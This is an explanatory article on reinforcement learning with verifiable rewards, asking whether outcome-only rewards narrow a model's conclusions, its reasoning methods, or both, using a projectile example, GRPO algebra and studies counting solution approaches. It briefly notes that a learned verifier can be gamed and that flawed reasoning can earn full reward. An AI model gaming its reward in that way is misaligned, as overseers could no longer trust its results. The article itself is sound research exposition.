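# Rewarding only the final answer: what it does to a model's conclusions and to its methods of reasoning

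## What does an outcome-only reward check, and why might it narrow a model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model answers each question several times, the program marks each response right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such programs, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the technique's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. According to the survey, RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The older reinforcement learning from human feedback instead scores responses with a second model trained on people's preferences.

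An outcome-only reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches an answer key. A model therefore gets full reward for reaching the expected answer by an unusual method, but none for a correct answer that is missing from the key. Critics fear that this training narrows models towards established answers, especially in science. It is less clear whether this concern applies equally to a model's conclusions and its methods of reasoning.

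One step of training runs as follows. The policy, which is the model regarded as a probability distribution over responses, receives a question *x* and samples a group of complete responses to it, called rollouts. Each rollout *y* contains some written reasoning and then a final answer in an agreed format. A verifier, the program that does the marking, extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key, the reference answer on file for that question. The reward is

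R(x, y) = 1 if answer(y) = key(x), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is outcome-only because the reasoning in *y* affects it only through the final answer. A process reward, by contrast, scores the intermediate steps. The formula checks the final answer against the key, so it rewards true answers only where the key is correct.

An update rule then turns rewards into changes in the model. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others in its group. For *n* rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout *i* is

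Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. Suppose two of eight rollouts match the key. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. As Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, put it, such a group teaches nothing. A strategy gains from training only if the model already tries it now and then, and it works while something else in the same group fails.

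### One question, four responses

Here is a school physics question. At what angle to the ground must someone throw a ball at 20 m/s for it to land 20 metres away on level ground, with gravity at 10 m/s² and no air resistance? The answer key gives 15°. A model might write any of these four responses.

The first uses the usual method. The range of a throw is v² sin 2θ / g, which here is 40 sin 2θ. Setting that equal to 20 gives sin 2θ = ½, so 2θ = 30° and θ = 15°.

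The second solution never uses the range formula. It represents the ball's launch and landing velocities as two arrows from one point. Both are 20 units long, one pointing θ above the horizontal and the other θ below, and the line joining their tips has length *gt*, the velocity gravity adds over a flight of *t* seconds. The area of this triangle is ½ × 20 × 20 × sin 2θ. It is also half the base *gt* times the height, which is the ball's horizontal speed. Horizontal speed times flight time is the distance of 20 metres, so the area is ½ × 10 × 20 = 100. Equating the two expressions again gives sin 2θ = ½, so θ is 15°. This method is valid, though few textbooks would use it.

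The third response uses the wrong formula for the range, v² sin θ / g, and gets 30°. It then halves the angle "because the ball spends only half its flight going up", which is not a valid reason to halve it, and gets 15°.

The fourth starts the same way as the first but uses the fact that the sine of 150° is also ½, which gives 75°. This high lob lands in the same place as the flat throw.

| Response | Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
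|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range formula | sound, usual | 15° | 1 | +0.58 |
| Velocity triangle | sound, unusual | 15° | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong formula, spurious halving | faulty | 15° | 1 | +0.58 |
| Range formula, second root | sound | 75° | 0 | −1.73 |

If these four make up one group, the triangle, the textbook derivation and the blunder all get the same push upwards. The lob gets a push downwards three times as large, although its physics is sound.

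Whether the verifier malfunctioned on the blunder depends on what its designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, meaning the verifier accepted something it should have rejected. If the designer wanted only correct final answers, the verifier worked as intended. The lob is a false negative in either case. A careful examiner would have asked for the smaller angle or put both in the key. But examiners can list only the answers they have thought of, which is a minor limitation in school physics and may be a serious one at the edge of a science.

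The example also shows why it is useful to distinguish a reasoning path from a method. A path is the sequence of written steps in one response, while a method is a strategy that many paths can share. Rewording the range-formula solution a hundred times, with different symbols and asides, would produce a hundred paths that all use one method. The first response uses the same method as the fourth but reaches a different conclusion, and it reaches the same conclusion as the second by a different method.

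There is some evidence that training can strengthen something more general than a particular reasoning path. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In these games, a default tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works but occasionally has stopped working for good, so after a few failures the player should try the other tool, such as a hammer. They then applied GRPO with a reward for winning. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine tool-and-obstacle pairs, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a certain pair during training, yet its probability of switching on that pair rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the reward reinforced the general skill of switching after the default fails. These models have about ten million parameters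 and operate in a toy world, so the result does not settle how a large model learns physics, but it does make it unsafe to assume that an update affects only the exact wording that was rewarded.

### Where the check comes from

In the ball example, the verifier compared the model's answer, as a string, with a written reference answer. Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers into those that compare an answer with a reference, those that execute the response (running a program against tests, or a formal proof through the proof-checking software Lean), and those that use another language model as the judge. An answer of 75° would pass if a small simulation that throws the ball and measures where it lands replaced the key of 15°. A check by execution accepts any answer that works, including ones nobody had listed.

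"Outcome-only" covers quite different situations. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery by AI, treats formal proof as the ideal case, because Lean's checker mechanically excludes false proofs of the statement it is given. It places scientific hypotheses at the frontier of knowledge at the other extreme, where the chance that a check accepts a true and very novel hypothesis may be close to zero. Measurement can check some of the cases in between. *Scientist World* (2026), a training environment for AI research systems, uses 1,500 research ideas that had already been tried out. It bases the reward for 777 of them on the score on held-out test data, and for the other 723 on how well the result generalised. Its developers excluded every reward based on a language model's opinion, so an idea that contradicts the literature can still do well if its measured results are good.

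King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives a reason to check answers by experiment where possible: "nature is honest". Experiments are noisy and hard to interpret, but nothing in the physical world is trying to mislead the experimenter. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise ranks executable and physical checks above learned verifiers, because a verifier that is itself a model can be gamed. But much of science can't be checked with a quick experiment. *Sci-CoE* (2026), a paper on training models in scientific reasoning, notes that exact-match rewards have worked well for mathematics and code but are far less direct for scientific questions, where a person or a model has to judge what an answer means. In practice, answers are then graded by a judge or against a key copied from what the field already believes, and the worry about narrowing is strongest when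 the key comes from the literature.

### The worry, and the two claims inside it

Its best-known statement is *The Einstein AI model*, a 2025 essay by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wolf was answering the prediction that AI would soon amount to a country of Einsteins in a data centre. He expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead, because "we're currently building very obedient students, not revolutionaries." His argument starts from his own career. He had been a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but as a doctoral student he found that he could hardly invent anything that was not already in a book, or challenge what he had learned. He contrasts such students with Copernicus, who, in his telling, went against his entire training set.

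Wolf criticized developers' use of hard questions with closed answers to measure progress, but he did not discuss reinforcement learning. Hollis Robbins, a former university dean who writes about higher education, makes that connection in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2026), where she describes reinforcement learning as setting benchmarks in advance and "rewarding conformity to the criteria". She reports that when she tries out ideas on the newest models, they push her hard toward consensus, telling her that she overstates or needs evidence. This is weak evidence about RLVR, because developers also train commercial chat models in other ways, including on human preferences, and a request for evidence is sometimes just good advice. But the mechanism she describes, in which whoever sets the reward fixes the acceptable answer beforehand, is the one to test.

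Other writers worry about a loss of variety in methods, a concern someone could hold while accepting every answer in the key. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, an essay comparing AI-driven science with the factory system, lists a more uniform science with less diversity of *approaches* as a possible effect. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) argues that a model cannot sample a solution to which it initially gives zero probability, so the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) restricts the discovery of "truly original reasoning patterns".

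Narrowing of conclusions means that a model increasingly tends to give the answers in the key. Narrowing of methods means that it tends to use fewer and fewer methods to reach its answers. Either can happen without the other. A model that always answered 15° but derived it in ten different ways would have narrowed only in its conclusions. A model that gave both 15° and 75° but always used the range formula would have narrowed only in its methods.

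Wolf comes close to separating methods from conclusions himself. Enthusiasts had cited "move 37", a famously strange move by a Go-playing program, to him as proof that AI can be original. He replied that it was still a straight-A student's answer to a question posed by the rules of Go, and that he fully expected AI to produce proofs more elegant than the best mathematicians'. So he accepts that AI will find unusual methods but denies that this answers his complaint, which is that AI lacks unorthodox conclusions and, beyond that, original questions. Fortune (2025) reports him making the same point, that inventing Go is the harder feat. Original questions are neither methods nor conclusions, since in RLVR the question always comes from someone else.

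The essay's claim that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is now out of date. Jeannot recounts that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Both the conclusion and the method were unexpected. But in mathematics a proof can settle a question against received opinion, so we can learn little from this case about training on answer keys drawn from a field's literature.

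Most of the measurements in this debate don't directly test either claim. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of questions for which the verifier accepts at least one of *k* sampled responses. If a single response to a question passes with probability *p*, the chance of at least one pass in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, a base model might have p = 0.1 on every question, while a trained model has p = 0.8 on 70% of questions and zero on the rest. With one try, the trained model scores 56% and the base model 10%. With 64 tries, the trained model scores 70% and the base model nearly 100%. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) cites several studies with this pattern, in which models after reinforcement learning fall behind their own base models at large *k*. The Decoder's report on one of these studies quotes its lead author, Yang Yue, as saying that RLVR does not let a model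 solve problems its base model could not. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss these findings alongside others that suggest real broadening, and warn that the choice of metric can reverse the conclusion.

A simpler problem with the metric for this question is that it counts accepted answers, so a model that solved everything by one method would have a perfect pass@k. A falling curve at large *k* could mean that the model has lost methods, or only that it repeats the same wrong answer more often. Some of the studies that Tu and colleagues review use a stricter measure that also requires a valid chain of reasoning. That measure would catch the halved-angle error, but it would not distinguish the solution that uses the triangle from the one that uses the range formula.

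A model can look diverse by one measure and narrow by another. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a large number of working scientists and had 26 language models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent preprints. The reasoning models proposed a wider range of ideas than the ordinary chat models, the opposite of what we would expect if outcome-only reward simply narrowed a model's ideas. Yet every model proposed "no effect" hypotheses less often than the human authors did. The study compared different models rather than one model before and after RLVR, and it measured hypotheses, which are candidate conclusions, rather than methods of reasoning.

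The reward formula treats the two kinds of narrowing differently. It penalises the lob for its conclusion but treats the triangle and the range formula the same. Taken at face value, it predicts a model that holds orthodox conclusions but is free in how it reaches them. That freedom could be valuable in science, because a method practised on settled questions can be carried over to questions that have no key. This difference changes what the worry predicts only if the formula's equal treatment of methods survives sampling and updating, which is far from guaranteed. The effect also depends on how often the key is wrong.

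## Is a reward that ignores the method neutral between methods once training runs?

The RLVR objective is as neutral between methods as its reward formula. For a question *x*, let Z(x) be the total probability that the policy gives to accepted responses, whatever method they use. The average reward on *x* is then exactly Z(x). Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that produces only accepted responses therefore gets the highest possible score, Z(x) = 1, so the objective doesn't favour any of these policies over another. For example, a policy that always solves the ball problem with the range formula scores the same as one that solves it with the range formula half the time and the velocity triangle the other half.

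A reward that is neutral between methods doesn't protect any of them. A model that keeps ten methods and a model that keeps one can both get full reward, so how many methods a model keeps depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

Many recipes also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With the penalty there is a single best policy, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each response while keeping the probabilities summing to one. The result is

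π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability for response *y* and R(y) is its reward. Every accepted response gets the same multiplier, exp(1/β), and a final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the base model solves the ball problem by the range formula with probability 0.40, solves it by the triangle with probability 0.04, and produces a rejected response with probability 0.56. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², about 7.39. The three weights become 2.96, 0.296 and 0.56, which rescale to 0.776, 0.078 and 0.147. The success rate rises from 44% to 85% and use of the triangle nearly doubles, but the odds between the two methods are still 10 to 1. If training reached this optimum, it would narrow the model's conclusions without changing its mix of successful methods.

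The reward treats all accepted responses equally, but a method can produce both accepted and rejected ones. If the model makes more slips with the triangle than with the range formula, the triangle receives less reward on average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) treats each strategy as a unit with its own average reward, and considers a penalty that takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Although this penalty becomes very large when the model drops something the base model did, the strategies other than the best one end up with a combined probability of at most β(1 − ν)/Δ, where ν is the best strategy's base probability and Δ is its lead in average reward over the runner-up. With β = 0.01, an alternative that starts with half the probability but succeeds ten percentage points less often ends with at most 5%. The calculation holds success rates fixed, whereas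 practice could raise them. But a model is likely to make more mistakes at first with a method it seldom uses, so this disadvantage would often fall on the unusual method.

### Common methods pull away

Suppose the two methods are equally reliable. GRPO gives every accepted rollout in a group the same advantage, A⁺, but a method that appears in six accepted rollouts is reinforced six times. In a group of 16 rollouts, the range formula appears 6.4 times on average and the triangle 0.64 times.

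Whether this matters depends on how a push changes a probability. Language models compute probabilities from scores called logits, and the odds between two responses depend on the difference between their logits. The odds stay fixed only if both logits rise by the same amount. In the ordinary gradient update, the method with ten times as many rollouts gets about ten times the rise. For two accepted methods y₁ and y₂, Lochab and colleagues find that the expected change at each step is

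E[Δ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))] = η · A⁺ · K · (π(y₁) − π(y₂)),

where *K* is the group size and η the effective learning rate. The change is positive whenever y₁ is ahead, and it grows with the lead.

This happens even without sampling luck. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that follows the exact gradient, as if it could sample every response in proportion to its probability. The log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* is its reward minus the current average. If both outcomes pass, the rate is (1 − Z)(pᵢ − pⱼ), which has the same form as the formula above.

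The table shows the probabilities that equation gives when started from the base probabilities in the example, and compares them with the optimum under the KL penalty. It treats all rejected responses as one item.

| Stage | Range formula | Triangle | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 to 1 |
| Optimum with KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.078 | 10 to 1 |
| Exact gradient, when 90% of responses pass | 0.872 | 0.028 | 31 to 1 |
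| Exact gradient, when 99% of responses pass | 0.980 | 0.010 | about 100 to 1 |

The triangle's share falls from 4% to about 1%, although every response that used it earned full reward at every step. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes how fast the shares move but not the path they follow.

When methods are equally rewarded, the common method's lead keeps growing, but more and more slowly as the model improves, because the factor (1 − Z) shrinks. The advantage GRPO gives a success also shrinks, from +1 when half the group passes to about +0.26 when 15 of 16 pass. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, which overstates its pace in this case.

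Lochab and colleagues tested their account on a policy small enough to observe completely. It chose among 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and they trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five runs each. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the output that started as the most probable came to dominate in all five runs. By the end, the entropy of the distribution over correct outputs, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, was about 16% of its maximum. With a milder initial imbalance of 1.5:1.2:1, the same output dominated in all five runs, and entropy was 32% of the maximum. With an even start, one output still came to dominate in every run, but it was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout.

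The even start is the most informative case because the base model had no preference, and chance differences in the early groups were enough to start the feedback. But the experiment matches the theory's assumptions almost exactly, with a separate logit for each output and one question repeated hundreds of times. It confirms that the algebra describes such a system, but does not show how closely a language model resembles it.

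### What finite groups miss

The exact gradient gives even a very rare method a small push, but a real group contains only the responses the model sampled. By the same calculation as for pass@k, a method with probability 0.005 appears in about 8% of groups of 16. In the other groups it gets no direct push, and its probability falls when that of the sampled accepted responses rises.

Lochab and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that a method below this sampling threshold cannot recover. A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about +3.9, fifteen times that of a success in a group where only one rollout fails. If the common method fails on a question and the rare one works, a single lucky sample therefore strongly reinforces the rare method. The feedback described above applies to questions that both methods can solve. On questions that the common method can't solve,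 which are a good reason to want another method, the same update can favour the rare one, provided that the model samples it at all.

Two other analyses focus on finite sampling. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains the loss of variety by two biases in training with a KL penalty. "Selection bias" means that a correct response is more likely to have its probability raised if its base probability is higher. "Reinforcement bias" means that the increase is proportional to the base probability.

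The reinforcement bias alone doesn't narrow the model's choice among correct methods. In the worked example, the range formula gained 0.376 and the triangle 0.038, and this ten-to-one difference in gains kept the odds between them at 10 to 1. The variety of correct responses doesn't change by Gai and colleagues' own measure either, because that measure divides by the square of the total correct probability and so stays the same when the probability of every correct response grows by the same factor.

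That leaves selection bias as the explanation. In this model, training uses an estimated reward, which is 1 only for correct responses that appeared in a sample from the base model. Correct responses that the sample missed get a reward of zero, as if they were wrong. If the triangle is treated as a single response with probability 0.04, a sample of 16 misses it 52% of the time. If it does, the optimum with β = 0.5 gives the range formula a probability of 0.831 and the triangle 0.011, which moves the odds from 10 to 1 to about 74 to 1. GRPO draws new samples at every step, so a single miss has much less effect in practice, but the example shows how a neutral optimum stops being neutral when training estimates the reward from a few responses.

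Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, ask how often a group has the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs but misses a rare correct method. If μ is the probability of any accepted response, τ the probability of one that uses the rare method, and *N* the group size, the chance of such a miss is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that the rare method doesn't appear. The other two remove the groups in which everything passes without it or everything fails. With the example's values, μ = 0.44 and τ = 0.04, the formula gives:

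| Rollouts in the group | Chance of an update that misses the triangle |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 8 | 71% |
| 16 | 52% |
| 32 | 27% |
| 64 | 7% |

The risk per group is greatest at intermediate group sizes, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare method. Lochab and colleagues used groups of eight for their language models, which is close to the peak for this example.

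Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated policy with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size, but some correct responses lost probability. This loss was greatest at intermediate group sizes and almost zero when each group had 131,072 samples, more than the number of possible responses. They warn against using the boundaries of this intermediate range to make predictions about language models, because the boundaries depend on the starting distribution. A large group also doesn't remove the pull described by Sinha and colleagues, because a method can keep its original probability and still become much less likely than another method whose probability grows faster.

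### The objective or the optimiser?

Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective itself and say that it occurs under any optimisation algorithm, but their proof covers only plain gradient ascent on the logits. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses the same kind of reward under a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution over responses rather than the logits. This cancels the factor π(y) that gave common methods larger rises, so every accepted response gets the same rise in its logit and the odds stay at 10 to 1 throughout training.

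A different update rule on the same objective preserves the odds, so the objective alone can't be what destroys them. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) also measured a loss of distinct solutions in trained models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, they take the same view, that the dynamics of training produce concentration and binary rewards do not themselves favour it. The equation from Sinha and colleagues covers an objective that consists only of expected reward. A KL penalty changes that objective, so their claim that the penalty makes no difference to the equation needs care. Under the usual penalty, the best policy keeps the base model's odds, as the example showed, although a small β may do little to hold a model near that policy during a finite training run.

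Even with a better update rule, the rare method could still disappear by chance. Under the natural gradient, nothing pulls the odds back once they move, so random differences between batches accumulate. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model this with equations from population genetics, where a gene with no advantage can still spread through a population or vanish by chance. The policy drifts among the correct responses until one or a few take over. If only two methods compete and the drift is neutral, each one's chance of taking over equals its initial share of the accepted probability. The triangle, with one eleventh of that probability, would take over in about one run in eleven and disappear in the rest.

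The two analyses therefore differ on how quickly a rare method can be lost and how reliably the initially favoured method becomes dominant, but in both the rare method is at risk. Practical training follows neither rule exactly, because common optimisers rescale the update for each parameter and a language model's parameters are not a list of logits for complete responses.

### Real models share parameters

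The most serious gap in the argument is its assumption that every method has a separate logit. Under that assumption, rewarding the range formula can harm the triangle method only by taking probability from it. In a real model the two solutions have much in common, such as resolving a velocity into components and finding the angle whose sine is ½, so training on one changes parameters that the other uses.

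Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model with such sharing in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They represent each output by a list of numerical features and compute its logit from those features and a set of parameters common to all outputs. Under exact gradient ascent, the change in an output's logit then has two parts. The first is the output's probability times its advantage, as before. The second is the sum of the same product over all other outputs, each weighted by how similar its features are to those of the first output.

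If the features of the triangle and the range formula overlap by a fraction *c*, and both methods resemble the failed responses equally, then under this equation they diverge at (1 − c) times the rate they would with no overlap. An overlap of one half halves the rate, because each success with the range formula also reinforces the triangle. If the triangle resembled the failed responses more than the range formula did, that would put it at a disadvantage. So shared features can protect a rare method or harm it, depending on which features it shares and with which responses.

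If the theory is to apply to real training, much of the effect must also come from sharing. Lochab and colleagues trained their language models on 10,000 problems for two passes, with eight rollouts per problem in each pass, so a model had only two groups of responses to any one question, compared with 300 updates in the 20-output experiment. Two small updates would hardly change the odds between separate logits. If a model loses methods under such a schedule, the likely cause is a preference shared across many questions, such as a growing tendency to begin with a standard formula. Training in the text games strengthened a general skill of switching tools, which makes this explanation plausible. But the theorems about a single question do not show how quickly a shared preference would have this effect.

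Giving a method full reward does little to help it if the model hardly ever uses it, so the reward's neutrality between methods is less reassuring. Shang and colleagues prove that when two reward functions differ only on outputs with very low initial probability, the resulting policies stay close together for a limited period of training, even with exact gradients. If a method is very rare at the start, marking it wrong every time instead of right would therefore make almost no difference to the policy during that period.

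The guarantee has limits, only some of which Shang and colleagues state. It covers one question in a simplified model, and longer training periods require an exponentially smaller initial probability. Similar questions on which the method is more common could also change the result. Still, the guarantee shows that a reward can permit an unusual method while doing little to encourage it.

### Real recipes reward more than the answer

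The reward discussed so far depends only on the answer. Developers may add terms for the format, length or language of a response, which depend on the written reasoning. A format reward encourages the model to put its reasoning and answer in set places, so that a program can find them. A language reward discourages switching languages partway through. Both mainly affect presentation, although a template built around numbered algebraic steps would suit some methods better than others.

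Length is more directly connected to method. Suppose the triangle solution takes more words and a length penalty lowers its reward by 0.1. At the optimum with β = 0.5, the odds against it rise from 10 to 1 to about 12 to 1. With β = 0.05, they rise to about 74 to 1.

In GRPO even a tiny penalty can have a large effect. If a group has eight correct rollouts, seven using the range formula and one using the longer triangle, an outcome-only reward makes every advantage zero and the model doesn't change. Deducting 0.05 from the triangle's reward before computing the advantages gives a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the triangle's advantage is −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. A deduction of 0.01 would give practically the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. When all the answers pass, the advantages depend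 entirely on any secondary term that the developers include in this calculation, and here that term strongly discourages a correct but lengthy method.

A limit on length can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty. Lochab and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens (word fragments) for two of their models and 4,096 for the third. The verifier cannot accept a sound solution that hits the cap before stating an answer, so a method that needs a longer derivation fails more often.

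Giving partial credit also departs from rewarding only the final answer. Shang and colleagues show that it can slow training if the initial model is much more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones, because the model can settle on the partly correct outputs for a long time.

The strongest influence on a model's mix of methods may be the examples it learns from before it receives any reward. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe the usual sequence as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, followed by reinforcement learning. If 99 of every 100 worked solutions in the examples use the range formula, the model is likely to enter reinforcement learning with odds of roughly 99 to 1 in favor of that formula. A KL penalty measured against this fine-tuned model then preserves the imbalance, and the ordinary gradient update widens it.

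## Do models trained this way use fewer methods?

In most experiments that counted methods before and after training, the trained models used fewer. The drop was moderate on ordinary mathematics problems and steep on a number puzzle, but very small in one series of models. The size of the measured drop depends a good deal on how researchers decide whether two solutions use different methods.

### Why varied wording is a poor guide

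The usual measures of variety compare the text of solutions. One counts the pairs of adjacent words that two solutions share. Another converts each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. A third counts distinct equations.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, compared such measures with human judgement. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint, such as coordinate versus classical geometry. The range formula and the velocity triangle would count as two approaches to the ball problem. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two annotators per pair.

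The measures that compared word pairs and meanings often failed to match the annotators' judgments, for two reasons. First, correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text whatever the approach, because they restate the conditions, set up the same quantities and format the answer in the same way. The median vocabulary overlap was 61%, and both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems above the median. Second, both measures were very sensitive to rewording. Small changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to place two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. A hundred rewordings of the range formula could therefore look more diverse than a set that included the triangle.

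Lee and colleagues then tested five measures on larger sets of solutions. All five usually distinguished a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. One measure, which uses a language model to break each solution into steps before comparing them, was no better than counting shared word pairs.

### Counting approaches in mathematics

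Lee and colleagues counted approaches directly by having GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions to each problem into groups, with instructions to merge doubtful cases. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs of solutions, while annotators agreed with each other on 80%. Agreement between annotators was 91% in intermediate algebra but 67% in both geometry and counting and probability. Guessing would give about 50%, since half of the pairs were meant to match, so what counts as a different method is still fairly uncertain in those two fields.

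Their measure of method coverage is the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions. If a model's *M* correct solutions fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the expected number of groups in a random draw of *N* solutions is

Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Each term is the chance that the draw includes at least one solution from group *i*. A model that solves the ball problem by the range formula and the triangle in the ratio 10 to 1 has a coverage of about 1.78, because 16 correct solutions include the triangle 78% of the time. At 100 to 1, coverage falls to about 1.15. The draw contains only correct solutions, so a model doesn't score higher simply by being right more often, as it would on pass@k.

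Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder collection, and coverage on MATH problems for which they had confirmed at least three workable approaches.

| Model | Correct at first try | pass@32 | Approaches per 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
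| 3B, base | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 |
| 3B, after GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 |
| 7B, base | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.956 |
| 7B, after GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.761 |

The number of approaches beyond the first fell by 40% in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. This count is more informative than the total because any set of correct solutions contains at least one approach. Both models still used more than one approach on average.

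The result for the smaller model is fairly robust. Three training runs with different random seeds gave an average coverage of 1.707, with a standard deviation of 0.091. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, coverage fell less, from 2.129 to 1.791. Training for 200 steps lowered coverage to 1.450 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, so coverage had not levelled off after 100 steps.

Coverage fell while pass@32 rose, so the two can move in opposite directions, although Lee and colleagues did not measure them on the same problems. They counted approaches only on problems that every version of the smaller model, including the base model, had answered correctly at least 16 times in 64. The base model could already solve these problems fairly often, which gives a common method the most opportunity to become more common relative to the others. The problems also came from the MATH training set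 that supplied the questions for GRPO, so part of the fall in coverage may be specific to questions the model was trained on.

Many easy problems have only one workable method, so a model can't come to use fewer methods on them. Using the same procedure, Lee and colleagues found at least three workable approaches for only 0.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 33% in MATH and 49% in OlympiadBench.

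### A puzzle with every solution listed

A judge can report only the methods that a model produced. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoid this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. If the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 24, for example, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 are solutions. A program can list every solution, counting trivial reorderings as one, so Zhou and Li could measure what share of all solutions a model found in 320 attempts.

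Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested saved versions of the model on 150 puzzles not used in training.

| Stage of PPO training | Correct at first try | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 0.097 |
| Step 25 | 0.5% | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 12.9% | 0.283 |
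| Step 150 | 32.3% | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 0.111 |

Zhou and Li emphasise that the share of solutions found fell from 0.337 to 0.111 after step 50. But the base model's share was only 0.097, so training first more than tripled it and then reversed nearly all of that gain. The base model's figure is hard to interpret because fewer than 3% of its outputs had a valid format, and it may have been capable of solutions that it could not yet present properly. The experiment therefore shows a large loss relative to an early stage of training, but not that the final model was capable of fewer solutions than the base model.

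The paper's table shows that accuracy rose about 5.6 times between steps 50 and 275, from 5.1% to 28.5%. Its text gives the increase as more than fiftyfold, which fits only if the comparison starts at step 25. Between steps 150 and 275, accuracy and coverage both fell.

Coverage also falls when a model stops solving some puzzles altogether, so Zhou and Li looked separately at the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. Coverage on these fell from 0.564 to 0.286, so the model had lost about half of its solutions to puzzles it could still solve. Coverage also fell in a public series of models that other developers had trained with GRPO, from 0.467 at step 25 to 0.268 at step 450, while accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9%.

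Countdown solutions are more fine-grained than methods in the usual sense. Both ways of making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 use the same kind of trial and error, and a mathematician would hardly call them different methods. Lee and colleagues' counts are closer to measuring the loss people worry about, such as algebraic proofs replacing geometric ones. Countdown's advantage is that researchers can find out what happened to the missing solutions.

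### Forgotten, or just not started?

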